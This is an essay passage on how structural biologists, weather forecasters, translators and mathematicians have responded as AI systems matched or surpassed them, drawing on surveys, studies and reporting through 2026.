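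Some work is valued both for its output and for the human effort behind it. Readers of a novel may care who translated it, and mathematicians want both the theorem and the understanding that comes from proving it. But hardly anyone cares who translated a dishwasher manual. Where customers want only the output, a profession can't protect itself by banning machines the way a tournament can. Difficulty is the point of a game, but these customers are glad when somebody removes it.

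### Structural biologists after AlphaFold

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids whose shape determines what it does in the cell and which drugs can attach to it. Finding one shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026).

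Another group, the structure predictors, try to calculate a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a blind contest called CASP, whose organisers treat a score of 90 out of 100 as being as accurate as an experimental result. Winners rarely averaged more than 40 until 2016. DeepMind's program AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

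In July 2021 DeepMind put a free database of 365,000 predicted protein structures online, and a year later it covered more than 200 million proteins. Kleywegt and Velankar, who had both worked on the database, recall in *Whither structural biologists?* (2022) that the news reached students during a crystallography course and made some question their choice of career. The two researchers expected experimentalists to spend less time finding structures and more time explaining what proteins do.

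Hill and Stein examined 61,638 protein structures that experimentalists added to the public archive between 2017 and early 2024, and found no drop in new structures after AlphaFold's release. More than 60% of the structures near the end of the period came from data collected after the release, so researchers were not just finishing old projects. Leading journals published as many papers on experimental structures as before.

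AlphaFold made some of the experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and record the pattern. The pattern lacks some of the information they need to rebuild the shape, so they usually start from the known structure of a similar protein. Structures used to be much harder to determine for proteins without a known relative, and researchers used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for them than for other proteins. By early 2024 the difference was under ten points. When researchers used the shortcut for proteins without a known relative, they started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

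AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, but a biologist may want to know what happens when a drug attaches to it. Hill and Stein also cite a comparison with about 100 experimental structures, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place.

Few structural biologists trust AlphaFold's predictions enough to skip the experiment. In a survey for a later version of Hill and Stein's paper, 6% said they did so always or most of the time, and 71% said never or usually not. These figures appear in *What Was AlphaFold?*, an essay by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a professors' group that is hostile to AI but quotes the passage directly. AlphaFold has not become the final authority in structural biology because researchers can check its predictions against experiments, whereas Go players have no check more reliable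 than the engines themselves.

#### Which proteins they turned to

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared 530,495 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. They estimate that high-confidence prediction of the whole protein raised the rate of new experimental structures by 41%. The increase came from further work on proteins already in the archive, which rose by 64%, while first structures of new proteins did not increase. Researchers produced more structures of proteins in alternative shapes or bound to other molecules, and fewer with previously unseen folds. Because the 41% comes from comparing well-predicted proteins with badly predicted ones, it does not measure growth in the field's total output.

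Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) are more optimistic in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*. Before AlphaFold2, the share of experimental work devoted to novel proteins was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. Then the decline stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the earlier trend.

The results are partly compatible, since a share that stops falling ends up above its earlier downward trend even if it doesn't rise. But a long decline can also level off by itself. Sun and colleagues point out that the extra novelty is concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because researchers need AlphaFold most when a protein has no known relatives, so novel projects would cite it even if it had not inspired any of them.

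There is better evidence that experimentalists shifted towards studying how proteins change shape and bind to other molecules than that they moved into unexplored areas. They also seem to work faster. According to the AAUP-NC essay, they now spend 40% of their time determining structures, down from 47%. If their total hours and output stayed level, each structure takes about 15% less time than before.

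Hill and Stein suggest that output may instead have stayed steady because tenured experts prefer to keep doing what they trained for. The journals' continued interest counts against this, although many of the referees are presumably structural biologists too and may share this preference. None of these three studies measures jobs or salaries, so the effect on those remains unclear.

#### The people whose task AlphaFold took over

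AlphaFold competed most directly with researchers who predicted protein structures. One of them, Greener (2025), recalls sorting the 2020 contest results and suspecting a faulty script because one group had won almost everything. Greener was first excited, then wondered where this left the field.

Five years later, according to Greener, the predictors mostly study and modify AlphaFold, build language models of protein sequences, or design new proteins, which has attracted a lot of venture funding. They still have plenty to do, but Greener complains that they put most of their effort into more prediction and design, and little into learning about biology from the predictions. Lee Sedol made a similar complaint about Go, but Greener thinks the predictors can still choose to go back to asking questions.

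People late in their careers may have fewer choices. In *An entire career in 10 seconds*, Dan-Cohen (2025) argues that excitement about young scientists' prospects has drawn attention away from those whose long research programmes may have suddenly ended. The evidence comes from interviews with one structural chemist, so it can't show how common this experience is.

### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters once drew maps by hand and judged from experience how the weather would develop. Computers have gradually taken over this work since 1955, when American forecasters began to receive routine computer forecasts based on the physics of the atmosphere. By the 1970s, statistical programs were converting these into local temperatures and chances of rain. In 1977 Leonard Snellman of the US National Weather Service warned of "meteorological cancer," his term for forecasters passing on the computer's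 guidance without thinking about it.

By the early 2000s, human forecasters added little to routine weather forecasts. Jeff Baars and Clifford Mass compared a year of the Weather Service's forecasts for 29 American cities with the average output of several statistical programs. The average matched or beat the humans in nearly every city. The humans did best relative to the programs on the first day of the forecast and when temperatures were far from normal. People often most need a good forecast when the weather is unusual, so a contribution that was small on average could still be valuable.

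Hurricane forecasters stayed ahead of machines for longer. At the US National Hurricane Center, they study many models before issuing an official forecast of a storm's track and intensity. In 2025, an AI model from Google DeepMind beat the official track forecast at nearly every lead time and the official intensity forecast at most lead times, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The official track forecast came second, ahead of the best blend of physics-based models.

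The forecasters' Atlantic track forecasts in 2025 were better than their 2020–24 average at every range, according to a summary of the official figures by CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University. For Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica that October, their average five-day track error was about half the recent norm. DeepMind's model was as good or slightly better, according to NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency.

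The official forecast combines human and machine work, since the forecasters could consult DeepMind's model during the season. On average, it was less accurate than the best model available to them. That is partly excusable in 2025, because nobody could know in advance that a new model would be the most accurate. Forecasters also avoid large jumps from one forecast to the next so as not to confuse the public, which may make their forecasts less accurate.

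In 2026 forecasters knew how good the model was, and it was still beating the official track forecast in early September, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). One and a half seasons is a short record, especially as the Atlantic had only 13 named storms in 2025. But if the model keeps beating the official forecast, it will be superhuman at predicting hurricane tracks.

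AI forecasts are not yet reliable for all kinds of weather. In 2025 the European forecasting centre's AI model predicted hurricane tracks better than the official forecasts did, but it showed no skill at predicting intensity. Bloomberg's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC's Blizzard* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an older American physics model consistently predicted New York's biggest snowstorm in a decade, while the AI models' forecasts fluctuated. DeepMind's hurricane model depends on a physics-based system for its estimate of current weather conditions.

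#### What is left for the forecaster

Wallace Hogsett, the Hurricane Center's science operations officer, gives "a resounding 'no'" when asked whether AI will replace human forecasters. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, he says they make sense of a growing number of models and explain the risk to the public. He also says the official forecast surpasses any individual model, which the center's own figures for 2025 contradict. His account of their work does not depend on that claim, but he has an obvious interest in defending his colleagues' jobs.

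A simple decision shows what a forecaster could still contribute. Suppose a port can spend $1 million on preparations that would prevent $20 million of damage if a hurricane hits. It should prepare if:

chance of a hit × $20 million > $1 million

The port should therefore act whenever the chance is above 5%. DeepMind's model can now produce up to 1,000 slightly different forecasts for the same storm. If the storm hits the port in 80 of 1,000 forecasts, the estimated chance is 8%, so the port should prepare.

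The port's managers can do this calculation without a meteorologist if the 8% is reliable and they know their costs. A forecaster can help by recognising when the model is wrong about this kind of storm. Many officials also have no such formula and need someone to explain what an 8% chance means for their town. The Weather Company's *The human intelligence behind the forecast* says that its meteorologists provide "expertise, judgment, and accountability." Accountability may last longest of the three, because a town can question a forecaster about a missed warning.

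AI has not yet caused the main job losses in weather forecasting. The US government cut hundreds of NOAA jobs in 2025 to save money, and by April half of the Weather Service's local offices had vacancy rates of 20%, according to BAMWX's *Dropping weather model skill scores highlights need for more human touch*. BAMWX has an interest in promoting human forecasters because it sells their forecasts, but the cuts did happen. They also reduced weather balloon launches, which supply data to both AI and physics models.

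### Translators

Translators have fared worse than the other two groups, although machines' advantage over them is less certain. A program translates far faster and more cheaply than any person, and into more languages than anyone could learn. But it is hard to establish whether it translates better, because two excellent translations of the same page can differ in almost every sentence.

Microsoft researchers said in 2018 that their system had matched professionals at translating Chinese news into English. Samuel Läubli and colleagues then had professional translators reassess its translations. The translators preferred the human versions more strongly when they read whole articles than when they read isolated sentences, where they could not see inconsistencies across the text.

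Today's language models read the whole document, which makes that test weak evidence of how well they translate. They translate routine manuals and emails well enough for many clients to use the result unedited. Professional translators probably still do better with literature, languages with little written training material, and contracts where a translator has to ask what an ambiguous clause means.

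Clients may choose a machine that does worse work than a professional if it is cheap enough. If a translator charges $2,000 to translate a manual and a program costs almost nothing, the client will use the program unless its extra mistakes are likely to cost more than $2,000. Tournament players have to beat their opponents, but a translation is often good enough even when a better one is available.

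#### Employment and earnings

The effect on jobs began long before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google released its Translate app in 2010 and found that greater use of the app went with lower employment of translators. They confirmed the result with a method designed to separate cause from correlation. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025), a shorter account of the research, adds that better machine translation reduced employers' demand for foreign language skills in general.

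Over the past five years, translators' share of US employment has fallen almost 20% from its peak, and their typical wage has dropped below the economy-wide average. These figures come from AI Directory's *AI tools changing translation work cutting demand for humans*, which summarises Financial Times reporting.

Freelancers may have lost more. *Will Humans Be Replaced by AI Translation?* describes a study of one online work platform where translators' earnings fell by 29.7% after ChatGPT's release, while web developers' earnings rose by 66.5%. Its author, Gomes, who writes for a company that sells translation software, disputes the study's conclusions. Earnings on one platform are weak evidence about a whole profession, because clients can take their work elsewhere. But a general slump on the platform can't explain the fall if web developers there were earning more.

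#### Correcting the machine

Many translators now do post-editing (correcting a machine's draft). It pays $0.05 to $0.15 a word, compared with $0.15 to $0.30 for translating from scratch, according to a Boing Boing article that Hult sent to a mailing list (*Translators are losing jobs to AI that produces "consistently mediocre results"*, 2026). The figures are rough, and the article also puts post-editing at 50–70% of the old rates, which does not match its price ranges.

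A lower rate per word doesn't have to mean a lower income. A translator who charged $0.20 a word and translated 300 words an hour made $60 an hour, and would make the same at $0.10 a word by editing 600 words of machine translation an hour. But a careful editor has to compare the draft with the original, which limits speed, and the translator also needs twice as many words from clients to fill the same day.

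Translators complain about the work itself as well as the money. One told the Financial Times, in *How AI has de-skilled translation*, that post-editing "loses all the parts that I love about it." Translators choose words and find a voice, and a machine's draft leaves them few of those choices. The article reports that many experienced translators refuse the work, that less skilled people are replacing them, and that more companies are dropping human correction. If so, post-editing may be only a temporary job.

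FeedBagel's *AI Translation Tools Disrupt Human Translators' Livelihoods as Work Dries Up* describes another translator, who lost about 70% of his income when work for the European Union dried up. He refuses post-editing because it helps train the software replacing him. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of the translators who replied said they had already lost work to generative AI. People who have lost work are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true share may have been lower.

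Some translators may find AI tools easier to accept than others do. Mao and Zheng (2026), in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?*, argue from earlier research that professionals with autonomy and expertise can treat AI as an extension of their own abilities. A translator who works directly for an author can decide when to use AI, while one who works for an agency often receives a machine-translated draft with the job.

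### Why translators lost more

| | Structural biologists | Weather forecasters | Translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine does better | Predicts a protein's usual shape without an experiment | Predicts hurricane tracks, and in 2025 mostly intensity too | Works faster and more cheaply; quality varies with the text |
| What experts now do | Study how proteins change shape and bind, often starting from predictions | Compare models, watch for errors, explain risks | Correct drafts, or translate texts where mistakes are expensive |
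| Jobs and pay | No clear figures; output steady | Losses mainly from government cuts | Fewer jobs, lower rates |
| How they describe their role | Explaining what proteins do | Making sense of the models for the public | Often as having lost its creative part |

Whether the machine surpassed the experts doesn't explain these differences. Hurricane forecasters have kept their role even though DeepMind's model beats the best of them, while translators lost work to programs that were plainly worse than they were.

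The effect on experts depended largely on how the machine's output was used. A predicted protein structure usually goes to another scientist, who needs it to plan an experiment, so readily available predictions made experts' other work more productive. A hurricane forecast goes to officials, who still have to decide whether to evacuate. A translated manual goes straight to the customer, so the translator has nothing left to do except check it.

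Experts also did better when they could choose how to use the machine. Structural biologists decide for themselves whether a prediction is good enough to start from, and public funders mostly pay them for new knowledge, which has no fixed limit. In translation, the agency can decide that a job will start from a machine's draft and cut the rate accordingly. Its clients want one particular text, so a translator who finishes it in half the time is paid for half as many hours.

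These explanations fit three cases, but the three fields differ in many other ways, including how long each has had the technology. Growth in the number of American translators slowed around 2010, and their share of employment fell steeply about a decade later. AlphaFold's predictions have been public for only five years.

Structural biologists' position also depends on AI remaining worse than they are at the questions they moved to. Mohnen and Gans point out that new experimental results become training data for later systems. Experimentalists who work out how proteins change shape and bind to drugs are therefore supplying the examples developers need to automate that work too.

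## How mathematicians responded in 2026

Mathematicians want theorems proved, and they also want to understand them. In the past these aims rarely conflicted, because a person who could prove a hard theorem almost always understood the proof. In 2026, AI systems settled several of the field's most famous problems, in some cases with proofs that no human has read.

### From school contests to the Riemann hypothesis

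Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) places the tipping point in July 2025, when several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Olympiad problems are hard, but they have known answers. From May 2026 AI systems began to settle famous questions that did not:

| 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI model disproves the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart |
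| July | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a system of polynomials has an inverse |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids can break down |
| October | OpenAI releases 722 mathematics papers, disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis (a central assumption about how hard some computing problems are) and proves that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a mathematical object |
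| 20 November | Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis |

In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) counted the famous open problems mathematicians had solved each year since 2015. They solved about three a year until 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. She used Wikipedia's list of problems and added three that its editors had not yet entered. The jump is far too large to result from how the list was compiled, but it overstates AI's share of mathematics as a whole because AI companies deliberately targeted famous problems.

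The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far a standard estimate of the number of primes can be from the true count. For instance, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is off by less than 1.1 million. Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note and released the proof itself as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every step. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Independent mathematicians had run several checking programs on it, according to Williams' *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026).

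Even people who followed the field closely did not expect this so soon. A month earlier Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, had publicly guessed that humans and AI would prove the hypothesis together around 2050, according to 凤凰网's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

The year's results differ greatly in how much a human can learn from them. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture fits in a social-media post, and a mathematician can check it by hand. Alpöge estimates that a readable version of the Riemann proof would run past 250,000 pages. Reading it at 20 pages every working day would take about 50 years.

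### Theorems as a currency

David Bessis, who left academic mathematics and founded a machine-learning company, described the underlying problem in April, before any of the famous results. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, argues that theorems had worked as a currency that stood in for understanding. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. The purpose of mathematics is to give people clearer concepts and a better understanding.
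2. A hiring committee can't easily judge understanding, but it can find out whether a proof is right.
3. Until recently, hardly anyone could prove a major conjecture without inventing new concepts along the way.
4. Mathematicians could therefore reward theorems and trust that they were also rewarding understanding.

Bessis offers his own career as an example. He thinks his most original work was a set of definitions in a paper he never submitted to a journal. He made his reputation with another paper, in which he used one of those definitions to prove an old conjecture. Mathematicians have traditionally looked down on people who explain mathematics. In a passage Bessis quotes, the English mathematician G. H. Hardy called exposition "work for second-rate minds."

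AI undermines the third step. In February, eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a test for AI made up of ten small questions from their own research. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who helped assess the answers, estimated that the AI systems had together solved six to eight of the questions. He found many of the correct solutions so badly written that he often couldn't tell what the main idea was.

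Bessis's other example is the start-up Math Inc, which used AI to translate Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning work on packing spheres into Lean. Volunteers had been working on the same translation for years and wanted general definitions that later projects could reuse. Math Inc produced 200,000 lines of code that nobody could build on. It also took the credit for being first, which left little reward for anyone who cleaned up the code afterwards.

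Bessis's essay placed several "oceans" between the First Proof questions and the greatest mathematical achievements, but AI systems crossed them in seven months. His point about unreadable proofs has held up better, since the Riemann proof is correct and nobody has read it. But he goes too far when he says that such proofs add nothing to mathematics. Mathematicians have spent a century proving results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and all of those results are now established without that assumption.

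An unread proof may also contain new ideas. MoveTheNeedle.news describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Pagel expects the 17 million lines to contain new links between branches of mathematics, but no one knows where they are. She calls this the extraction problem. She finds the truth of the hypothesis almost the least interesting part of the news, because hardly anyone doubted it.

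Bessis and Pagel therefore agree that human understanding is what counts, but disagree about whether a machine's proof is a poor source of it. The answer depends on how much of the proof people or other AI systems can turn into ideas a person can understand.

### Grief and excitement

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London once dismissed mathematical AI in Live Science as "doing things that humans know how to do already." By October 2026 he accepted that language models were solving problems that humans could not, and he was delighted. In *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena, he says he wakes up every morning excited about the future of his field, even though Anthropic finished a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before the project he had been leading.

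Buzzard sorts his unhappy colleagues by the stages of grief. He puts the Association for Human Mathematics under denial. Its members promise not to publish AI-generated work and can also pledge not to use AI at all. One member, Peter Scholze, has said he will "die on that hill." He holds the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics. Buzzard puts under depression a doctoral student who was stuck on one step of a proof until ChatGPT solved it at the first attempt, which left the student wondering what the point of it all was.

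The scheme is unfair to some of these people, as Buzzard partly concedes, because it makes every objection look like a stage on the way to acceptance. Scholze has decided not to use AI in his work, but he can hardly be in denial about what it can do, since he discusses its results in detail. He complains, for example, that AI gave only equations for its record-breaking elliptic curves, while the previous record came with a geometric explanation.

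Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist in Texas, describes a loss much like Lee Sedol's. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes him as writing that he never expects to prove another theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it." Others are cheerful. Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields medallist, called the Riemann proof a good omen, according to 凤凰网. He expects mathematics to become more like physics or chemistry, with machines giving answers first and people then working out why they hold and choosing the next questions.

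These are the views of well-known mathematicians with secure jobs. Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices." *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (Howlett, 2026) points out that a few months earlier, any one of the summer's results would have been enough to win a young mathematician a coveted job.

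### What young mathematicians told a survey

Three graduate students at MIT meant to survey only their own department. The questionnaire spread to nearly 60 institutions, and 268 graduate students and postdocs answered anonymously. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives these results:

| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of staying in academic mathematics since mid-July | about 70% lower | 9% higher |
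| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Getting a tenured job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Each percentage is a share of respondents. The survey came out at the end of October, so it does not reflect the Riemann proof.

The survey is the best measurement so far of how young mathematicians feel, but it is weak evidence of how many will leave. People in distress had more reason to fill it in and pass it on. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% also counts the same as someone who has already applied for other jobs. Permanent research posts have always gone to a minority of people who earn doctorates in mathematics, so the researchers would need answers from an ordinary year for comparison.

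More than 60% of mathematicians pay for AI subscriptions themselves, 凤凰网 reports, and about 17% spend $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. The article attributes this spending mostly to fear of falling behind others who use AI.

AI has also made some mathematicians secretive. In one incident from the survey, a visitor joined a research group's discussion of a problem its members had worked on for months. Everyone agreed to solve it without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed the group leader a complete AI-generated proof. Other respondents no longer discuss unfinished work at conferences or list future directions at the end of their papers, because somebody with a good model could finish the work in days.

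Enrolment figures cannot yet show whether the fears about recruitment are justified, because most students who began a doctorate in autumn 2026 had applied the previous winter, before the famous problems were solved. The first class to choose mathematics with full knowledge of those results will start in 2027.

Students are hearing alarming forecasts from people with a stake in them. In September Ken Ono told about 150 people at Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. Ono had left academia for Axiom Math, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics. According to the Quanta article, the audience was so angry that people interrupted him on every slide.

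### What a proof checker leaves open

A proof checker has taken over one old job of the expert referee, which was to confirm that every step follows. Several questions remain:

| Question about an AI proof | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does every step follow? | A proof checker |
| Is the formal statement the theorem that the company announced? | Experts who read the definitions |
| Does the proof credit earlier work? | Experts who know the literature |
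| Why is the theorem true? | People who can explain the argument and reuse it |
| Does it matter? | The mathematicians who decide whether to build on it |

Buzzard shows in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that the second question is easy to get wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Buzzard writes a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as grammatical, but nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of the wrong statement.

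This risk is small for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib, a Lean library curated by human experts, already contained the statement in a few lines. Other theorems need thousands of lines of new definitions to state. Axiom Math's system proved the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills thousands of pages. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that they are right is that the proof went through.

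OpenAI's October papers show how far a "Lean-checked" label can mislead. Fewer than half of the 722 came with any Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems that did, the code doesn't even state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, which dates from 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary. (Mathematicians have since found a sign error that sank three of the papers without Lean code.)

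#### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI took its Yang–Mills proof to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and proving that it exists is half of a Millennium Prize problem. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that a computer had settled whether the proof was valid. The committee had to decide whether it proved the announced theorem.

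The committee found two problems that no proof checker could have caught. The formal statement that OpenAI offered as a test was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had built was Yang–Mills theory, and OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

The committee had no official power. OpenAI had approached its members, and their verdict carried weight because physicists respected them, much as Go players once listened to Go Seigen. The committee lost some goodwill by withholding the proof while it worked, which caused a public row. On 25 November it released everything it had. It still thinks a short delay is useful, but says physicists should set such a policy through wider discussion, rather than leaving it to the group that applies it.

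#### Trusting the library

Guu (2026), who helped put a famous theorem about symmetry into Lean, also warns of "semantic debt" in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*. This debt builds up when people reuse definitions whose meaning nobody has checked. A later update can also change a definition's meaning while all the code still compiles. Guu concludes that users still have to rely on the judgment of maintainers and expert communities.

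Mathematicians have kept more authority than Go players have. A Go engine both finds moves and rates them, and nobody has a more reliable standard to check it against. In mathematics, separate programs do these jobs. Claude found the Riemann proof, and checkers that other people had written confirmed it. A checker can have faults (Lean had one that could have let a false proof through), but running several makes an undetected error much less likely. The checkers don't assess which theorems deserve attention.

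### Working on a machine's proof

Some mathematicians have started rewriting machine proofs so that people can follow them. Within days of the Riemann announcement, a group at Waterloo and other universities began writing a guide to the proof in the ordinary language of number theory, ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports. Douglas and colleagues also plan meetings to help the wider community understand the new results in their field.

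According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers thinks that mathematicians' main job could become choosing from "a vast sea of AI-generated mathematics" and writing books about what they find. He would give more credit to those who explain machine results than to those who generate them. He fears a world with plenty of theorems and no community of human experts.

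Many young mathematicians don't want to spend their careers digesting AI proofs. More than half of the survey's respondents said they would rather leave than do nothing else. Some doubted that anyone would pay for this work, and expected AI to take it over too. When asked why they had chosen mathematics, respondents put deep understanding and beauty ahead of solving problems. One compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain tops, which bears your weight but teaches you nothing about the valley below. This comparison helps explain why people who value deep understanding would reject the work, even though explaining a proof also requires it.

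In October the Simons Foundation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced a $15 million programme to fund workshops, check AI results and develop standards. One mathematician calculated that the same money would pay for a few dozen two-year postdocs, and objected that the programme mostly helps the AI companies make sense of their own output.

### Credit, jobs and the end of "ownership culture"

In September more than 20 Fields medallists, including Tao and Scholze, published a declaration against companies using open problems as benchmarks. Over 7,200 mathematicians signed it within days. An independent advisory group of senior mathematicians asked the companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models and to fund human understanding of whatever they released, though neither this group nor the signatories can compel the companies to act.

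Mathematicians can change how they reward one another. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want the profession to abandon what they call its ownership culture, in which careers depend on who proved a theorem first and how many papers they have published. An AI model can now produce a decent result within an hour, so a list of papers no longer shows what its author can do. Etingof and Gerovitch propose that departments judge candidates through talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work.

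Changing how mathematicians judge one another would be less radical than it sounds. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) describes how Italian mathematicians in the sixteenth century won jobs through equation-solving duels, so they kept their methods secret. Euclid owes his fame more to organising known results than to discovering new ones. Universities mostly defer to mathematicians' opinions of one another, so the community could change its criteria without anyone's permission.

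Bessis gives the best reason for caution. He dislikes the old honour code but credits it with limiting arbitrariness and nepotism, because a correct proof counted no matter who wrote it. A talk or a week of joint work favours candidates who are confident, fluent in English and able to travel. A department with several hundred applicants also can't spend a week with each of them, so it would still need a way to draw up a shortlist. Etingof and Gerovitch's proposal would measure something that matters, which the old code no longer does, but it would be less fair, and no department has yet shown how well it works.

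Some mathematicians are optimistic about jobs because they expect students to still want human teachers, and because universities have endowments they can spend only on mathematics. A survey respondent disagreed, saying that a university can either pay $40,000 a year for a postdoc or buy a professor $2,000 worth of AI. Both could be right, because teaching and endowments protect permanent jobs better than the temporary ones that young researchers need first.

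#### What a thesis shows

A doctoral thesis used to train its author, contribute to knowledge and show that the author could do research. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that a thesis no longer shows by itself that the student has learned anything. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes directing a machine from mathematical judgment, which requires knowing the subject from the inside. Somebody with very little technical knowledge may be able to get a sophisticated argument out of a model without having that judgment.

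An oral examination directly tests whether a student understands a proof. An examiner can change one assumption in the theorem and ask which step of the proof fails. Students can answer if they worked out the proof themselves or studied a machine's proof thoroughly, but not if they only passed it on. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) advises students to keep to proven ways of learning, share ideas with other people and organise with their fellow students over their working conditions. The last suggestion may matter most for students whose supervisors now tell them to ask the AI, as some survey respondents reported.

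### How far the comparison with Go goes

Mathematicians argued about Go well before 2026. Boston Review describes a syllogism that circulated among them: AI solved Go, Go is a game, mathematics is a game, so AI will solve mathematics. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, argued this more seriously, calling mathematics a closed system with rules, like Go and chess. Bessis and the German Mathematical Society reject that description.

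They are right that mathematics is not closed, since mathematicians can always define new objects and ask new questions, whereas Go has a fixed board. But humans won't necessarily be the ones to answer those questions. Go programs improved by playing millions of games, each with a clear result they could learn from. A proof checker gives a similarly clear result for a proof, however open-ended the subject. No program tests as reliably whether a new definition will be fruitful, so Hinton's comparison fits proving theorems much better than choosing concepts.

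Mathematics changed faster than Go did. Go professionals went from the first defeat of a champion to daily use of superhuman engines in about three years. The Riemann proof came only 16 months after the 2025 Olympiad. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University said that mathematics had changed more in two months than in the previous hundred years (Chu, 2026, *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*). Universities admit students and hire once a year, so they have had little time to respond.

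It is harder to say whether machines have overtaken mathematicians as a community. AI has proved theorems that generations of specialists could not, so there is a strong case that machines are better at proving a given statement. But people chose the problems and often guided the search, companies used enormous amounts of computing power, and nobody has run a contest between machines and mathematicians on equal terms.

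Access differs too. Anyone can download a Go engine that no human can beat, but the strongest mathematical systems belong to a few companies, and OpenAI produced many of its results with an internal model. OpenAI said in November that it would offer free access to as many as 200,000 researchers, which would help with the cost but leave the company setting the terms.

Go players could also fall back on tournaments that ban engines. Professional mathematicians have no such contest, and a voluntary ban is as hard to enforce in research as in correspondence chess. The research group with the untrustworthy visitor discovered this. A deeper obstacle is that once a machine proves a theorem, no mathematician can be the first to prove it, whereas two Go players can always start a new game, however strong KataGo is. Anyone who now proves the Riemann hypothesis unaided will have achieved something astonishing,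 but will be the second to prove it.

Mathematicians' livelihoods are better protected than those of Go professionals, who depend on sponsors and spectators. Most academic mathematicians work for universities that need them to teach, and engineers and scientists will still need people who can use the results. Public interest in mathematics has also grown. *Lessons from Chess* (2026) notes that popular podcasts have started inviting mathematicians to explain the news, and urges the profession to use the attention quickly. It warns against departments full of old people reminiscing about better days. But the chess boom had little to do with Deep Blue's victory, so a few months of attention don't guarantee new students.

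Solved problems are still useful for training in both Go and mathematics, perhaps more easily in mathematics, where students have always built skill by working through exercises with answers in the back of the book. A Go student then has to play tournament games without help, and will lose without the skill. Mathematics students used to face a similar test when they reached an open problem. Now a model may solve it for them, and the nearest thing they have to a tournament is an oral examination. Researchers measured Go professionals' moves before and after engines arrived, but nobody has measured how well mathematicians reason unaided. A department could begin by giving each year's doctoral students the same kind of oral examination and keeping the scores.

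## What these cases show about human agency and gradual disempowerment

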